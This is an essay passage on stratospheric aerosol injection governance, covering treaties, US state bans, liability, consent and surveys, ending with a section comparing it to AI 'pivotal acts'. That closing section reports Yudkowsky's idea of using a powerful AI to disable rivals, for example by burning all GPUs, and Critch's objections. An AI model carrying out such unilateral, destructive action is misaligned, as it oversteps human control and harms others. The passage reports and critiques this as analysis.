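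Selling releases also creates customers, and Make Sunsets had more than 875 by April 2025. Each had paid for cooling that people downwind had no say in. The releases are small enough that this lack of consent is mostly a matter of principle. It would become a practical problem if a richer company released thousands of tonnes and justified it with the same argument, that it was acting within the law and the planet could not wait.

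One useful effect of the launches was that they made officials examine their powers while the amounts released were still trivial. David Bookbinder of the Environmental Integrity Project, who petitioned NOAA in 2024 for stricter reporting and a plan to regulate such releases, worries much less about Make Sunsets than about someone who starts putting tons of material into the stratosphere. He told Inside Climate News that NOAA could ask that person for information but could not make them stop.

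## What international and national law says

No treaty deals specifically with stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), so governments that objected to its use would have to rely on agreements written for other purposes. Suppose a government announces that from next year its aircraft will release 2 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year into the stratosphere, enough to cool the planet by perhaps 0.1 to 0.25 °C. The aircraft would stay in the country's own airspace, so the government would not need anyone else's permission to fly them.

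| Instrument | Who is bound | Would it forbid the flights? | Who could enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biodiversity convention's 2010 decision | Nobody strictly, though 196 parties stand behind it | It asks states not to go ahead | Nobody |
| ENMOD treaty, 1977 | Nearly 80 states, including the US, China and Russia but not France | Only if the aim was to harm another party | UN Security Council |
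| Ozone treaties, 1985 and 1987 | Every UN member | Possibly, if ozone loss did significant harm | Mostly the parties, by persuasion |
| London Protocol's 2013 amendment | Nobody yet | No | Nobody yet |
| UN Convention on the Law of the Sea | About 170 parties, not the US | Only if the flights harmed the sea | International courts and tribunals |
| Duty to prevent cross-border harm | Every state | Possibly, and it would require an assessment first | A court whose authority both sides accept |

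### The biodiversity convention's "moratorium"

The Convention on Biological Diversity's 2010 text on geoengineering, which appears in its *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity*, calls on governments to ensure that no geoengineering that may affect biodiversity takes place until there is "an adequate scientific basis" for it and the risks have been properly considered. Campaigners and many officials call this a moratorium, but the text is weaker than that. A footnote extends the provision to any technology that deliberately reduces sunlight on a large scale, which clearly covers the announced flights.

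But the paragraph invites governments to "consider the guidance below", according to their "national circumstances and priorities". A government could consider the guidance, reject it and say that it had done what the parties asked. The paragraph also exempts small scientific studies in "a controlled setting", if they are needed to gather specific data and have been thoroughly assessed beforehand. A laboratory would plainly qualify and a national fleet would not, but it is arguable whether a balloon releasing a kilogram of powder would.

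The parties reaffirmed the 2010 decision in 2012 and noted that no geoengineering method met basic criteria for effectiveness, safety and affordability. They had no common view on which body should control the technology. They had asked governments to report what they had done to carry out the decision, but later noted that very few had replied, according to InforMEA, a UN portal on environmental treaties.

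At their 2024 meeting in Cali, Colombia, the parties used firmer language about their earlier decisions on geoengineering, urging one another "to ensure their implementation". ETC Group's *CBD reinforces geoengineering moratorium* (2024) presents this as a step beyond 2010. It was a political step, but urging states to implement guidance does not make the guidance legally binding. ETC Group also reports that Saudi Arabia alone blocked a paragraph, proposed by Pacific island states led by Fiji, that warned of "serious and irreversible impacts" and of uncontrolled field experiments.

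The next meeting, in Yerevan in October 2026, does not appear to have changed much. A draft from a year earlier, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Biodiversity and climate change* (2025), would have urged parties to "take into account" the existing decisions, which is milder than the Cali wording. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that governments approved all the major texts. But the official announcement of the results, the Convention's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026), does not mention geoengineering. Three weeks later, a campaign alliance was still citing the 2024 decision in *COP31 Slammed for Putting Risky and Dangerous Technologies Over Real Climate Action*, a statement published by the Global Justice Ecology Project (2026).

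The convention has 196 parties (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 27 July*, 2026). The United States signed it in 1993 but never ratified it, and is the only UN member outside it. The United States is one of the two states best able to continue a large programme against opposition, and it therefore has no duties under the convention.

### Weapons, ozone and the sea

The ENMOD treaty bans "military or any other hostile use" of techniques that alter the environment, if the effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe. SAI would easily have effects that large. But the treaty covers only the use of these techniques to injure another party, and it expressly exempts peaceful uses. A government that said it was cooling the planet for everyone's benefit would be outside the ban, even if it knew some countries would probably suffer. A party that suspected hostile intent could complain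 to the Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain could each veto any action.

The ozone treaties come closer to a binding limit on sulphur, and the United States belongs to them. Under the 1985 Vienna Convention, governments promise to control activities in their jurisdiction that are likely to cause harm by changing the ozone layer. Since sulphate would probably delay the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole, other countries could argue that the flights broke this promise. The operator would answer that the harm was small, or smaller than the harm from warming. If the two sides had not agreed to go to court, either could ask for a conciliation commission, which could only make recommendations.

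The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has tighter rules, but they apply only to listed chemicals, and sulphur dioxide is not on the list. The parties could add it by amendment, as they did in 2016 with hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerants that warm the climate but do little damage to ozone. However, an amendment binds only the states that ratify it, and the announcing government could decline to ratify.

The only treaty text written specifically to regulate geoengineering is a 2013 amendment to the London Protocol on marine dumping. It would forbid placing matter in the sea for any listed type of marine geoengineering unless the rules allowed a permit. So far the list contains only ocean fertilisation. Two-thirds of the parties must accept the amendment for it to take effect, and more than ten years later only a handful had done so. Even in force, it would not cover particles released in the stratosphere.

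It could eventually matter for marine cloud brightening. According to the timeline in DSG's *Governance and Policy*, the parties reaffirmed in October 2025 that marine geoengineering, including methods that alter clouds, calls for precaution, and they revived a working group to look for gaps in the rules.

The law of the sea has stronger courts. Parties to the UN convention can generally take one another before a tribunal without fresh consent, and a tribunal can order a state to stop an activity while it hears the case. In May 2024 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea gave an advisory opinion on climate change at the request of a group of small island states. It found that greenhouse gas emissions count as marine pollution, and that marine geoengineering would break the convention if it turned one type of pollution into another.

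A state objecting to SAI could try to extend this reasoning by arguing that the operator was replacing heat with sulphuric acid. That argument would be hard to win, because the sulphur would fall thinly over the whole planet, adding to a much larger amount from industry and ships. The convention also defines pollution as introducing substances or energy into the sea, and SAI mostly keeps energy out. Even if the objecting state won, the operator might ignore the ruling, as China did when a tribunal set up under the same convention ruled against its claims in the South China Sea in 2016.

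### The duty not to harm other countries

The oldest relevant rule comes from an arbitration between Canada and the United States over sulphur dioxide. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, drifted across the border and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another state, if "clear and convincing evidence" establishes the injury. It ordered compensation and limits on the smelter's emissions.

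This duty has since become part of customary law, the unwritten rules that bind every state. The duty requires due diligence, the care a responsible government would take in the circumstances. Before the first flight, the announcing government would have to assess the likely effects on other countries, notify them and consult them in good faith, but it would not need their agreement.

A government that skipped these steps would break the law, but a court might not stop the programme. In 2010 the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had failed to give proper notice before authorising a pulp mill on a river it shares with Argentina. The judges saw no proof that the mill was polluting the river unlawfully and let it keep running.

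The Court strengthened the duty in its advisory opinion of July 2025. It held that every state, whether or not it has joined the climate treaties, must use all the means at its disposal to prevent significant harm to the climate system, and that the standard of care is stringent. It also held that states owe this duty to the world as a whole, so a country could complain without having suffered special damage. However, the opinion was about greenhouse gases, and no court has yet ruled on SAI.

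Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues, who defend non-use on grounds of precaution, rely partly on these opinions. They point out that the courts treat precaution as part of due diligence, and they cite the Court's confirmation that 1.5 °C is the main agreed temperature goal of the Paris Agreement. According to the University of Amsterdam's summary, they regard a large overshoot as a failure to meet that goal and argue that using SAI to manage it would compound the failure. The argument from precaution is stronger than the argument from the temperature goal, because missing the goal does not in itself make it unlawful to reduce the resulting heat, and the Paris Agreement neither authorises nor forbids SAI. A government could claim that its flights served the agreement's temperature goal, but they would not excuse it from the agreement's duties on emissions.

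The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only between states that accept its authority. Among the ten states that Horton and colleagues consider technically able to deploy, Britain, Germany, Japan, Canada and India have accepted it in advance, all with reservations. The United States, China, Russia, France and Brazil have not. If one of the five permanent members of the Security Council lost a case, it could veto enforcement of the judgment. A ruling would still help an injured state, which may lawfully respond to a proven breach in ways that would otherwise break its own obligations, such as suspending a trade concession.

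### Deadlock at the UN Environment Assembly

Governments have twice tried to start filling these gaps at the UN Environment Assembly, which meets in Nairobi and includes every UN member. In 2019, Switzerland and partners including Mexico and Senegal requested an assessment of geoengineering and its governance, but the United States, Saudi Arabia and Brazil blocked the proposal. The United States preferred to leave the subject to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and objected to language about precaution, which the European Union wanted to keep. The proposal also covered carbon removal, so it threatened more interests than a text on SAI alone would have.

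The split was different in 2024, when the Swiss proposal for an expert group covered solar geoengineering alone. *Governance and Policy* lists Guinea, Senegal, Monaco, Georgia and Israel among its first co-sponsors. The African group demanded a non-use mechanism, which put it at odds with Guinea and Senegal, and Mexico, which had partnered with Switzerland in 2019, now opposed the proposal. Opponents worried that an expert group would make the technology look legitimate, while governments that wanted to keep research open would not accept a text pointing towards a ban. The Assembly works by consensus, so the proposal failed even though it sought only to gather information.

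The Assembly met again in December 2025 but adopted nothing on solar geoengineering. The UN Environment Programme has continued its work on the subject without a new mandate. It held a workshop on the science with the World Meteorological Organization in May 2025 and published its working paper a year later. This work keeps governments informed, but the programme's officials cannot negotiate rules for them.

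### American bans and the alliance behind them

American state legislatures have moved much faster than the UN. Tennessee passed the first ban in April 2024. It prohibits releasing chemicals or equipment into the air within the state "with the express purpose of affecting temperature, weather, or the intensity of the sunlight". Louisiana and Florida followed in June 2025. Florida made violations a felony punishable by up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $100,000. DSG's timeline, which runs to September 2026, lists no other state bans, though it may be incomplete.

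By spring 2025, legislators in over 30 US states had introduced bills to ban geoengineering, and eight states had already rejected them, according to Legal Planet's *The Politics of Geoengineering Are Getting Stranger*. Much of the bills' wording is identical, which suggests a common source. The main website promoting them, Zero Geoengineering, links to sister sites opposing genetically modified crops, 5G networks and compulsory vaccination.

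Legal Planet attributes the bills to the combined influence of the populist right and the populist left. The right-wing supporters are opponents of vaccines and pandemic restrictions, many of whom believe that aircraft are already spraying the public, while those on the left are environmentalists who distrust large corporations and technological fixes. Fossil fuel companies had kept almost entirely silent, although both supporters and opponents of research had expected them to promote solar geoengineering.

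The alliance has had difficulty in the dry western states, where farmers want cloud seeding and some legislatures pay for it. A ban on altering the weather would also end cloud seeding, so several western legislatures have narrowed their bills to solar geoengineering, which has annoyed the bills' promoters.

In July 2025, after deadly floods in Texas that some blamed on cloud seeding, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene introduced a federal bill modelled on Florida's law. Greene left Congress the following January, and federal law still requires operators only to report what they do. Britain had a similar debate in June 2025, after more than 159,000 people signed a petition to make geoengineering illegal, but Parliament did not legislate.

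In practice, these bans mainly restrict small companies and university experiments. They would not stop the announced flights. Florida can punish someone who releases a balloon in Orlando, but not a foreign air force whose particles drift over the state, and a state generally cannot use its criminal law to stop a US federal programme.

### New instruments and who would pay for harm

Several expert bodies have proposed international institutions that would begin with discussion rather than a ban. A UN advisory board on multilateral cooperation recommended a forum on climate-altering technologies in 2023. In May 2025, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers recommended a global governance forum and a mechanism for reviewing the science. The International Law Commission, which drafts legal texts for the UN, advised in 2021 that states should undertake large-scale modification of the atmosphere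 only with "prudence and caution" and subject to existing law. Neither the proposals nor the Commission's advice would bind a government that announced deployment.

The UN General Assembly could act without that government's consent by asking the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on SAI. It obtained the court's opinion on climate change this way, after a campaign led by Vanuatu. An opinion on SAI would not be binding, but it would settle some of the arguments above before anyone had built a fleet and had a stake in defending its use.

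Liability is harder to settle, because a state normally owes compensation only if it has broken a rule, and a careful, lawful geoengineering programme could still ruin a harvest. Under space law, a state that launches a satellite must pay for damage on the ground even if it was not at fault. The Soviet Union eventually paid Canada 3 million Canadian dollars after a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered debris over the north of the country in 1978. But Canada could trace the debris to the satellite, and no state could trace a drought to a geoengineering programme in the same way.

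Suppose a country would have five severe droughts a century without SAI and has eight with it. SAI accounts for three of the eight, or about 38%. A court that asked whether SAI had more likely than not caused a particular drought would reject all eight claims. If the operator instead had to pay three-eighths of the losses from each drought, it would pay for three droughts' worth of damage over the century, which is the harm it did. That rule requires both sides to accept a climate model's estimate of the number of droughts with and without SAI, and the leading models disagree about regional rainfall.

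They would also have to agree on which climate to use as the baseline. Suppose the country had five droughts a century in the cooler past, would have twelve in a hotter world without SAI, and has eight in a hotter world with it. The operator could say that it had prevented four droughts a century. The country could reply that it still had three more than in the past, and that the operator's own emissions had helped cause the warming.

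Joshua Horton and David Keith have suggested insurance that pays automatically when a measurement, such as rainfall, crosses an agreed threshold. Vulnerable countries would get money quickly, without having to prove in court what caused the harm. A policy paying $1 billion for each severe drought would cost at least $50 million a year if droughts came five times a century, and at least $80 million if they came eight times. An operator that paid the premiums would therefore have a financial reason to avoid programmes that insurers expected to cause droughts. But such insurance would cover only the harms that somebody had thought to measure, and termination shock could bring claims from most of the world at once, more than any insurer could pay.

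## Who may decide: consent, the Global South and public opinion

A government planning SAI flights would have a legal duty to consult other countries, but it would not need their agreement. Whether it should is a moral question, and the ordinary idea of consent does not fit it well, because individuals could not opt out of a cooler climate the way a patient can refuse an operation.

Some philosophers faced a similar problem in explaining why people should obey governments, and argued that anyone who stays in a country has silently agreed to its rule. David Hume replied in 1748 that one might as well say a man consents to a captain's authority by staying on a ship, even if others carried him aboard asleep and he could leave only by jumping into the sea. People living under an SAI programme could not leave, so their silence would not count as agreement. Somebody entitled to speak for them would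 have to agree expressly, or the programme would need a justification other than consent.

### Why a veto for every state is not neutral

The most demanding rule would require every state to agree. Even if each of the 193 UN members independently had a 99% chance of agreeing, the chance that all would agree would be only 0.99^193, or about 14%.

Requiring unanimity also favours whatever happens when states fail to agree, which in this case is continued warming that nobody consented to either. A Pacific island losing land to the sea never approved the emissions responsible, and a large emitter's veto could deny the island a remedy.

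In the 2026 paper *Earned Consent*, Niñoval Pacaol and Mary Eimeren Tumulak argue that consent may not be absolute and that others could override the refusal of major emitters, according to Geoengineering News (2026), in *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (May'2026)*. The idea has some justice, but a country's high emissions don't make its farmers any less exposed to drought. The rule would also need a measure of responsibility, since India is one of the largest emitters in total but emits less than the world average per person. China and the United States, the two largest emitters, are also the states best able to stop a programme they had refused.

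Consent to SAI would also have to last for decades. A patient can usually withdraw consent, but a country that changed its mind after forty years could not safely demand an immediate stop, because of termination shock. Many of the people affected by then would have been children, or not yet born, when the programme began. An agreement to start would therefore need rules on who may change the dose and how the programme would wind down.

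### How the choice of rule decides the outcome

Suppose some governments propose to cool the planet by 0.3 °C. Of the 193 UN members, 130 are in favour, and 70% of the world's people live in those countries. Of the 40 countries most exposed to harm, 15 are in favour. Several Indigenous peoples refuse consent. Climate models predict that most people in poor countries would be better off.

| Standard | What it requires | Result |
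|---|---|---|
| Consent of every state | 193 of 193 | Fails |
| Two-thirds of states | 129 of 193 | Passes |
| Three-quarters of votes, weighted by population | 75% | Fails |
| Majority of the most exposed countries | 21 of 40 | Fails |
| Consent of Indigenous peoples | Agreement of every people affected | Fails |
| Good results | Most people in poor countries gain | Passes, if the models are right |

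Governments that disagreed about SAI would also disagree about the voting rule, because many could work out in advance which rule would produce the outcome they wanted.

Giving each state one vote would give Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, the same say as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Weighting votes by population, which Weitzman proposed along with the three-quarters threshold used here, would leave small islands with almost no influence over a decision that might determine whether they survive. Both rules also depend on governments representing their people, which is doubtful where people cannot remove their government.

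Giving the most exposed countries a special say seems fairer, but those countries face different risks. Bangladesh is in great danger from warming, while Niger might be in greater danger from a badly designed SAI programme. Someone would also have to decide which countries are most exposed, partly by using climate models that project different changes in regional rainfall.

People also disagree about how strong that say should be. Thompson (2026), who works at DSG, defines a legitimate decision as one that the people most affected have "real agency to shape", through a process that others can check. But Thompson describes the engagement rules of the new research governance platform as "strengthening legitimacy, not creating vetoes". The agricultural economist Md. Sadique Rahman, in *What Do People in Bangladesh Think About SRM?*, calls for vulnerable nations to have "veto power or significant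 input". These are very different powers, because a country with only significant input could object to a deployment that it expected to cause a drought but could not block it.

The UN's 2007 declaration on the rights of Indigenous peoples asks governments to seek their free, prior and informed consent, not just their input, before approving projects that affect their lands. This standard works best when a project has a specific location, as in the Canadian ice-thickening trials, where two communities could agree to work near their homes. SAI would affect all of the roughly 476 million Indigenous people in the world. Letting each people refuse would make the rule even harder to satisfy than unanimity among states, while letting none refuse would set the standard aside for the project with the widest effects. The Saami Council's objection to the Swedish balloon flight shows that a people may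 also refuse the technology itself, not just the use of its land.

The International Union for Conservation of Nature, whose members include governments and campaign groups, took a softer approach in October 2025. According to the timeline in *Governance and Policy*, its motion calls for an inclusive process to develop a policy that respects Indigenous peoples and local communities.

These problems do not arise if a programme is justified by its results, that is, by whether it would leave people better off, especially the poorest. This argument is strongest in an emergency, when many people could die while states wait for agreement. But a doctor who cures a competent patient against the patient's will has still done wrong, and the government running an SAI programme would probably also be the one reporting whether it had worked. The test is more useful for rejecting programmes than for authorising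 them. Expected harm to the poorest is a good reason to reject a programme even if most states have voted for it, but an expected benefit does not by itself entitle one government to act for everyone.

### An imposition or a chance to lead

The debate includes two opposed claims about the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The first is that SAI would be another imposition by rich states, which caused most of the warming and would now control the global temperature. The African ministers' call for a non-use agreement fits this view, as do the fears of Bangladeshi climate experts, who told Rahman's team that their country could be sidelined because it lacks money and negotiating power.

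The other claim is that poor, hot countries have the most to gain from cooling and should therefore lead the research. The Indian government's policy think tank, NITI Aayog, has set up a working group to evaluate the risks of solar geoengineering and develop a governance framework, with extreme heat as a main concern. Some physical evidence points to a benefit. Oloniyo, Abiodun and colleagues found in simulations that SAI would reduce dangerous heat in Africa but only partly reduce the risk to people, which also depends on how many are exposed and how vulnerable they are. Another study listed by Geoengineering News found that SAI could reduce extreme monsoon rain but increase the risk of drought in some regions.

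Both claims could be true of the same country. Bangladesh might benefit from cooling and still have good reason to object if the United States or China decided the amount. The Global South also has no single interest. By the usual UN classification, it includes both Saudi Arabia, an oil exporter that has repeatedly blocked international texts on geoengineering, and islands that rising seas may cover.

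### What the Degrees Initiative pays for

The Degrees Initiative, the British organisation that funds scientists in developing countries, grew out of workshops held in those countries. Irvine's *Developing world research into solar radiation modification just doubled* reports that participants stressed the need for home-grown research. In 2018 the organisation began giving grants to teams to model the effects of solar geoengineering on their own regions. That round was worth $900,000 and covered topics such as drought in South Africa and rice and maize harvests in the Philippines, according to Eco-Business' *With cash infusion, developing nations boost sun-dimming research*. A second round of the same size went to researchers in 15 countries.

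The Degrees Initiative's *Grants* now reports a total of over $5 million in grants for more than 259 researchers on 42 projects in 27 countries. Some have studied the spread of malaria in South Asia and the water cycle in South America. Since 2024 a separate fund has paid for work on ethics, economics, governance and public opinion. Four more modelling teams were due to start in January 2026. The Degrees Initiative (2025) says it was the first to make such research possible in almost every country.

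The Degrees Initiative calls its funds the largest solar geoengineering research programme in the world. It may be the largest by number of researchers, but not by funding, since its grants amount to roughly 2% of all known funding for the field. Some of its scientists have since won larger grants. *UK's Advanced Research + Invention Agency funding will support climate data access* (2025), published by Degrees, reports that researchers who entered the field through the organisation lead five ARIA projects, and that Degrees and its partners also received £2 million from ARIA.

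Critics doubt that this gives the Global South much control. Chalmin argues in *The Degrees Initiative* that institutions in the Global North dominate the organisation's management and influence the modelling teams. Degrees has paired teams with established climate modellers, most of whom work in rich countries. Such pairing is a normal way to train people in a new field, but the mentors also pass on their view of which questions matter.

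Chalmin also objects that most of the modelling teams simulate SAI deployment, and that two-thirds of their studies use the IPCC's worst-case emissions. Modellers use high emissions because a large change in climate stands out more clearly from natural variation. But comparing SAI with an extremely hot future makes it look more useful than comparing it with the 2.4 °C or so of warming that current national plans imply. Degrees, which says it is neutral on whether anyone should use SAI, could answer this criticism by funding more studies with moderate emissions, and some that compare SAI with spending the same money on irrigation or flood defences.

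### What 30,000 people said

*Public perceptions and support of climate intervention technologies* (Baum, Fritz and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of public opinion on solar geoengineering. In late 2022, the researchers surveyed 30,284 people online, in 30 countries and 19 languages. Each participant read short texts about one of three groups of technologies, so only about a third answered questions about solar geoengineering. The others considered ways of removing carbon dioxide, such as planting trees.

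Respondents in the Global South supported SAI and the other solar methods significantly more than those in the Global North. When asked which policies they would support before anyone used solar geoengineering, 61% in the South and 45% in the North chose national funding for research and development. Respondents in the North were close to neutral on SAI, giving it an average score of 3.11 on a scale where 3 means neither support nor rejection, according to Irvine in *Landmark study shows the Global South is more supportive of SRM geoengineering*.

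Respondents in the Global South worried more than those in the Global North that solar geoengineering would weaken the will to cut emissions and spread risks unfairly between rich and poor countries. Northern respondents worried more about side effects and threats to people and nature.

Experience of climate change may explain part of the gap. In the South, 53% of respondents had been through a major natural disaster in the previous three years, compared with 33% in the North. Baum and colleagues found that age mattered even more. Once they controlled for a country's average age, whether it was in the North or South no longer made a significant difference.

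That does not show that the support comes from young people. Countries with younger populations also tend to be hotter and poorer, and 30 countries are too few to separate these influences reliably. Using individual responses from the same survey, *Demographics shape public preferences for carbon dioxide removal and solar geoengineering interventions* found that support for SAI falls with age in the North but hardly changes with age in the South. Something about living in the South therefore seems to matter as well, but it accounts for only about 2% of the variation in people's support, and youth for about 0.3%.

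The sample leaves out many of the people with the most at stake. The eleven Southern countries include Singapore, Saudi Arabia and China, but none that the UN classes as least developed, such as Niger or Chad. The survey was online, so it also misses people without internet access. Even so, the survey is a great improvement on earlier research, in which the United States, Britain and Germany made up more than 60% of the countries studied.

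These results are in tension with the African ministers' position, since Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa were all in the survey's more favourable group. The survey cannot show whether the ministers misjudged their publics or know more about the risks than respondents who had just read a paragraph on the subject.

### How unfamiliar questions produce unstable answers

Most people who answer these surveys have only just heard of solar geoengineering. The Centre for Future Generations' *What Europeans think about solar radiation modification* cites surveys in which 75% of Austrians and over 65% of Britons had never heard of SAI. *Public concerns about solar geoengineering research in the United States* (Buck, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports that the idea was new to 57.5% of the 3,076 Americans surveyed. Asked what came to mind first, 110 people mentioned solar panels and 13 recalled the episode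 of *The Simpsons* in which Mr Burns blocks out the sun.

People will usually answer a question even if they have no settled view, and small changes in wording can then affect their answers a lot. Baum and colleagues warn that their results may reflect uninformed "pseudo-opinions". Their policy question asked what people would support "before using these types of technologies", which assumes that somebody will use them. A ban was among the least popular answers, but people could choose as many options as they liked, and not ticking a ban does not necessarily mean opposing one. Irvine thinks the wording instead favoured a ban, because the option described a ban on technologies "deemed risky". Campaigners and their critics should both be careful about citing this result as support.

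American surveys on research have produced very different totals.

| Survey | Support research | Oppose research |
|---|---|---|
| Mercer and colleagues, 2011 (with Canada and Britain) | 72% | 14% |
| Mahajan and colleagues, 2019 | 81% | Not given (7% strongly) |
| Rosenthal, 2023 | 50.3% | 16% |
| Buck and colleagues, 2025 | 32.6% | 43.7% |

Buck and colleagues caution against reading the table as a collapse in support. Their introductory text listed several risks, which may have put people off. The wording probably doesn't fully explain the lower support, since they based the text on Rosenthal's, and Rosenthal found much more support. Politics may also have contributed, as about half of Democrats in the 2025 survey supported research, compared with 19% of Republicans. The researchers also recruited extra people from five regions, including northern West Virginia and north-central Oklahoma.

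Opinions can keep changing after a survey ends. Buck and colleagues cite work by Braun and others in which people became more accepting of solar geoengineering over time after first reading about it.

### Belief in "chemtrails"

Some survey respondents think solar geoengineering is already happening. According to the chemtrail theory, the white trails behind aircraft contain chemicals that governments or elites are secretly spraying. The trails are ice, which forms when water vapour from the engines freezes in cold air.

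In the 2025 American survey, 20% thought it somewhat or completely true that the government has a secret programme to spray harmful chemicals from aircraft, and 39% were unsure. Almost 21% believed that the government is already spraying to counteract global warming, and half were unsure. These beliefs do not appear to be spreading quickly. In a 2016 survey that Buck and colleagues cite, 9% of Americans thought the theory completely true and another 19–29% thought it somewhat true. That total is higher than in 2025, though the questions differed.

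Chemtrail believers were less likely to support research, but even if all of them opposed it, they would make up less than half of the opponents. In that extreme case, they could still change which side is larger, because 41% of everyone else would support research and 29% would oppose it. The real effect is probably much smaller. When Buck and colleagues added chemtrail belief to a statistical model that already included age, politics and similar factors, it explained only another 3% of the variation in support.

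The belief may also result partly from distrust rather than cause it. Buck and colleagues interpret it as a distorted form of environmental concern, which they call "para-environmentalism". One interviewee described metals in the snow, vanishing birds and bees, and a forest gone quiet, and blamed all of it on aircraft. Correcting the chemistry would not address this person's suspicion that powerful people alter the environment without asking. Buck and colleagues recommend giving people accurate information before such beliefs take hold and having experts answer questions in real conversations. A campaign that treats believers only as misinformed could confirm their feeling that someone is manipulating them.

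### What people think after longer discussion

Workshops can reduce the problem of uninformed answers, because people hear from experts and have time to change their minds. For *Deliberating Stratospheric Aerosols for Climate Geoengineering and the SPICE Project* (2013), Pidgeon, Parkhill and colleagues ran day-and-a-half workshops with members of the British public before SPICE's planned balloon test. Almost all participants were willing to let the test go ahead, but very few were comfortable with using stratospheric aerosols.

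They also questioned the order of the research. One thought it could waste money to test a delivery system before anyone knew whether the technique worked. Others asked whether results from a one-kilometre hose would apply to a 20-kilometre one, and who would be responsible for what came next. Specialists were asking much the same questions.

In autumn 2025, 52 people from across Britain spent more than 17 hours discussing solar geoengineering in a dialogue run by the firm Hopkins Van Mil and co-commissioned by a public research funder, the Natural Environment Research Council (NERC). *Solar radiation modification: a public dialogue* (Hopkins Van Mil, 2026) reports strong support for computer modelling, mixed views on outdoor experiments and much less support for deployment. Only a few participants ruled out deployment altogether, and many saw it as a last resort. Those open to it would accept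 it only if global governance was in place, emissions were cut first, and no country or region was harmed. No known design for SAI could guarantee that no country or region would be harmed, so the participants who accepted deployment in principle had set conditions that would probably rule it out.

The organisers chose participants to broadly reflect the population, but drew them from people who had already volunteered for similar events. The choice of speakers also mattered, as one participant said that hearing from a scientist who did the research "turned my whole mind in favour of it". Chad Baum, who led the 30-country survey, told SRM360 in *UK Public Dialogue Finds Support for SRM Research, With Reservations* that the participants' principles closely matched those of many researchers. He took this as a sign of how quickly the public can come to understand the subject. Participants may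 also have absorbed the principles from the researchers who briefed them.

The Bangladeshi study, which Degrees funded, found differences between groups that a national average would hide. For *Stakeholder and expert opinion of solar radiation modification in South Asia*, Rahman, Sarker and colleagues (2026) interviewed climate experts and held focus groups with farmers, students and officials. Many farmers were enthusiastic because drought and heat were already damaging their crops. The experts were wary and wanted more proof, and policymakers tended to put adaptation and emission cuts first.

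The farmers know best how heat is affecting their fields, but some hoped SAI would also relieve drought. It might not, because it reduces rainfall on average and could alter the monsoon. Their enthusiasm is good evidence that they badly need help, but weaker evidence that they would choose SAI if they knew how it might affect their rain.

### What opinion research can add to legitimacy

Governments can use surveys and workshops to learn what people fear, which conditions they would set, where officials have misread them and which questions experts have overlooked. But the results do not amount to consent, because someone who ticks "somewhat support" has not authorised anybody to act, and a majority in one country cannot give permission on behalf of another. Workshops are also too small to represent a nation. Even the forums that Kaplan, Nelson and colleagues (2019) held in Boston and Phoenix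 had only 171 participants in total.

Consultation adds more legitimacy when a refusal could change the decision. The SPICE workshops came close to this, because the research councils were withholding money for the balloon until a panel had considered the public's response along with other evidence. Participants in the British dialogue of 2025 had less power over the research they discussed. NERC's parent body announced the £10.5 million modelling programme on 24 September, partway through the workshops, so participants could influence how the work was done but hardly whether it began. NERC says the participants' principles will shape its future approach. Thompson warns that an "inclusive-looking but hollow" process provokes a backlash. People who later learn that their answer could not have mattered may also trust the next consultation less.

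Hopkins Van Mil recommends a global citizens' assembly, whose members would come from many countries and follow the research as it develops. Such an assembly could show whether people from Nigeria, Bangladesh and Norway would still disagree after hearing the same evidence and one another's reasons. It could bind their governments only if those governments had agreed beforehand to follow its advice, and a state determined to deploy would have little reason to agree.

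## Parallels with unilateral AI deployment and pivotal acts

Some people who fear artificial intelligence (AI) have argued that one AI developer should act for the whole world by using its own AI to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. They call this a pivotal act, and they argue for it for much the same reasons that others would let one government use SAI in an emergency.

### What Yudkowsky means by a pivotal act

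Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects AI far more capable than people to kill everyone unless its makers first learn to give it the right goals. One careful developer would not remove this danger, because a careless one could build its own system months later. *Pivotal act*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work that Yudkowsky helped to write, defines the term as an act that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. By late 2021, researchers were using it for good events that "upset the current gameboard".

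The definition is deliberately narrow so that people cannot stretch it to cover whatever they already wanted to work on. An AI that prevented every hostile superintelligence from arising would count, as would one that copied fifty human researchers into computers and ran them at 10,000 times normal speed, giving them time to solve the problem. Curing cancer would not count, because dangerous AI could still arrive afterwards.

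Yudkowsky's best-known example of a pivotal act is burning all GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Andrew Critch, 2022) quotes him as writing that there are no "pivotal weak acts", meaning that an AI too weak to be dangerous would also be too weak to stop all the others. If so, anyone who wanted to perform a pivotal act would first have to build a dangerous AI and trust it.

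### Critch's objections

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, the AI researcher Critch (2022) agrees that AI could cause human extinction, and that even if the first developer built a safe system, another would probably build an unsafe one unless the world prevented it. He denies that the first developer should therefore destroy the others' hardware. Long before it could do so, he argues, it would probably have surprising capabilities to show influential outsiders, who could then help regulate the technology.

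He also thinks the plan would do harm before anyone carried it out. Staff willing to attack other companies would distrust outsiders and, as the team grew, one another. Rivals who heard of the plan would fear for their property and even their safety, and would hurry to finish first.

*Claim: Credible plans for a "pivotal act" may drive AI race dynamics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a game to study this effect. Two equally capable developers each decide whether to race. Racing risks a catastrophe, which gives both a payoff of −1. If there is no catastrophe, the winner controls all later AI. Suppose the risk is 30% whether one or both race, and the payoff is 1 for winning and −0.5 for living under the rival's control. If both race, each has an even chance of winning.

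| One developer's choice | Its result if the rival holds back | Its result if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −0.65 |
| Race | 0.40 | −0.125 |

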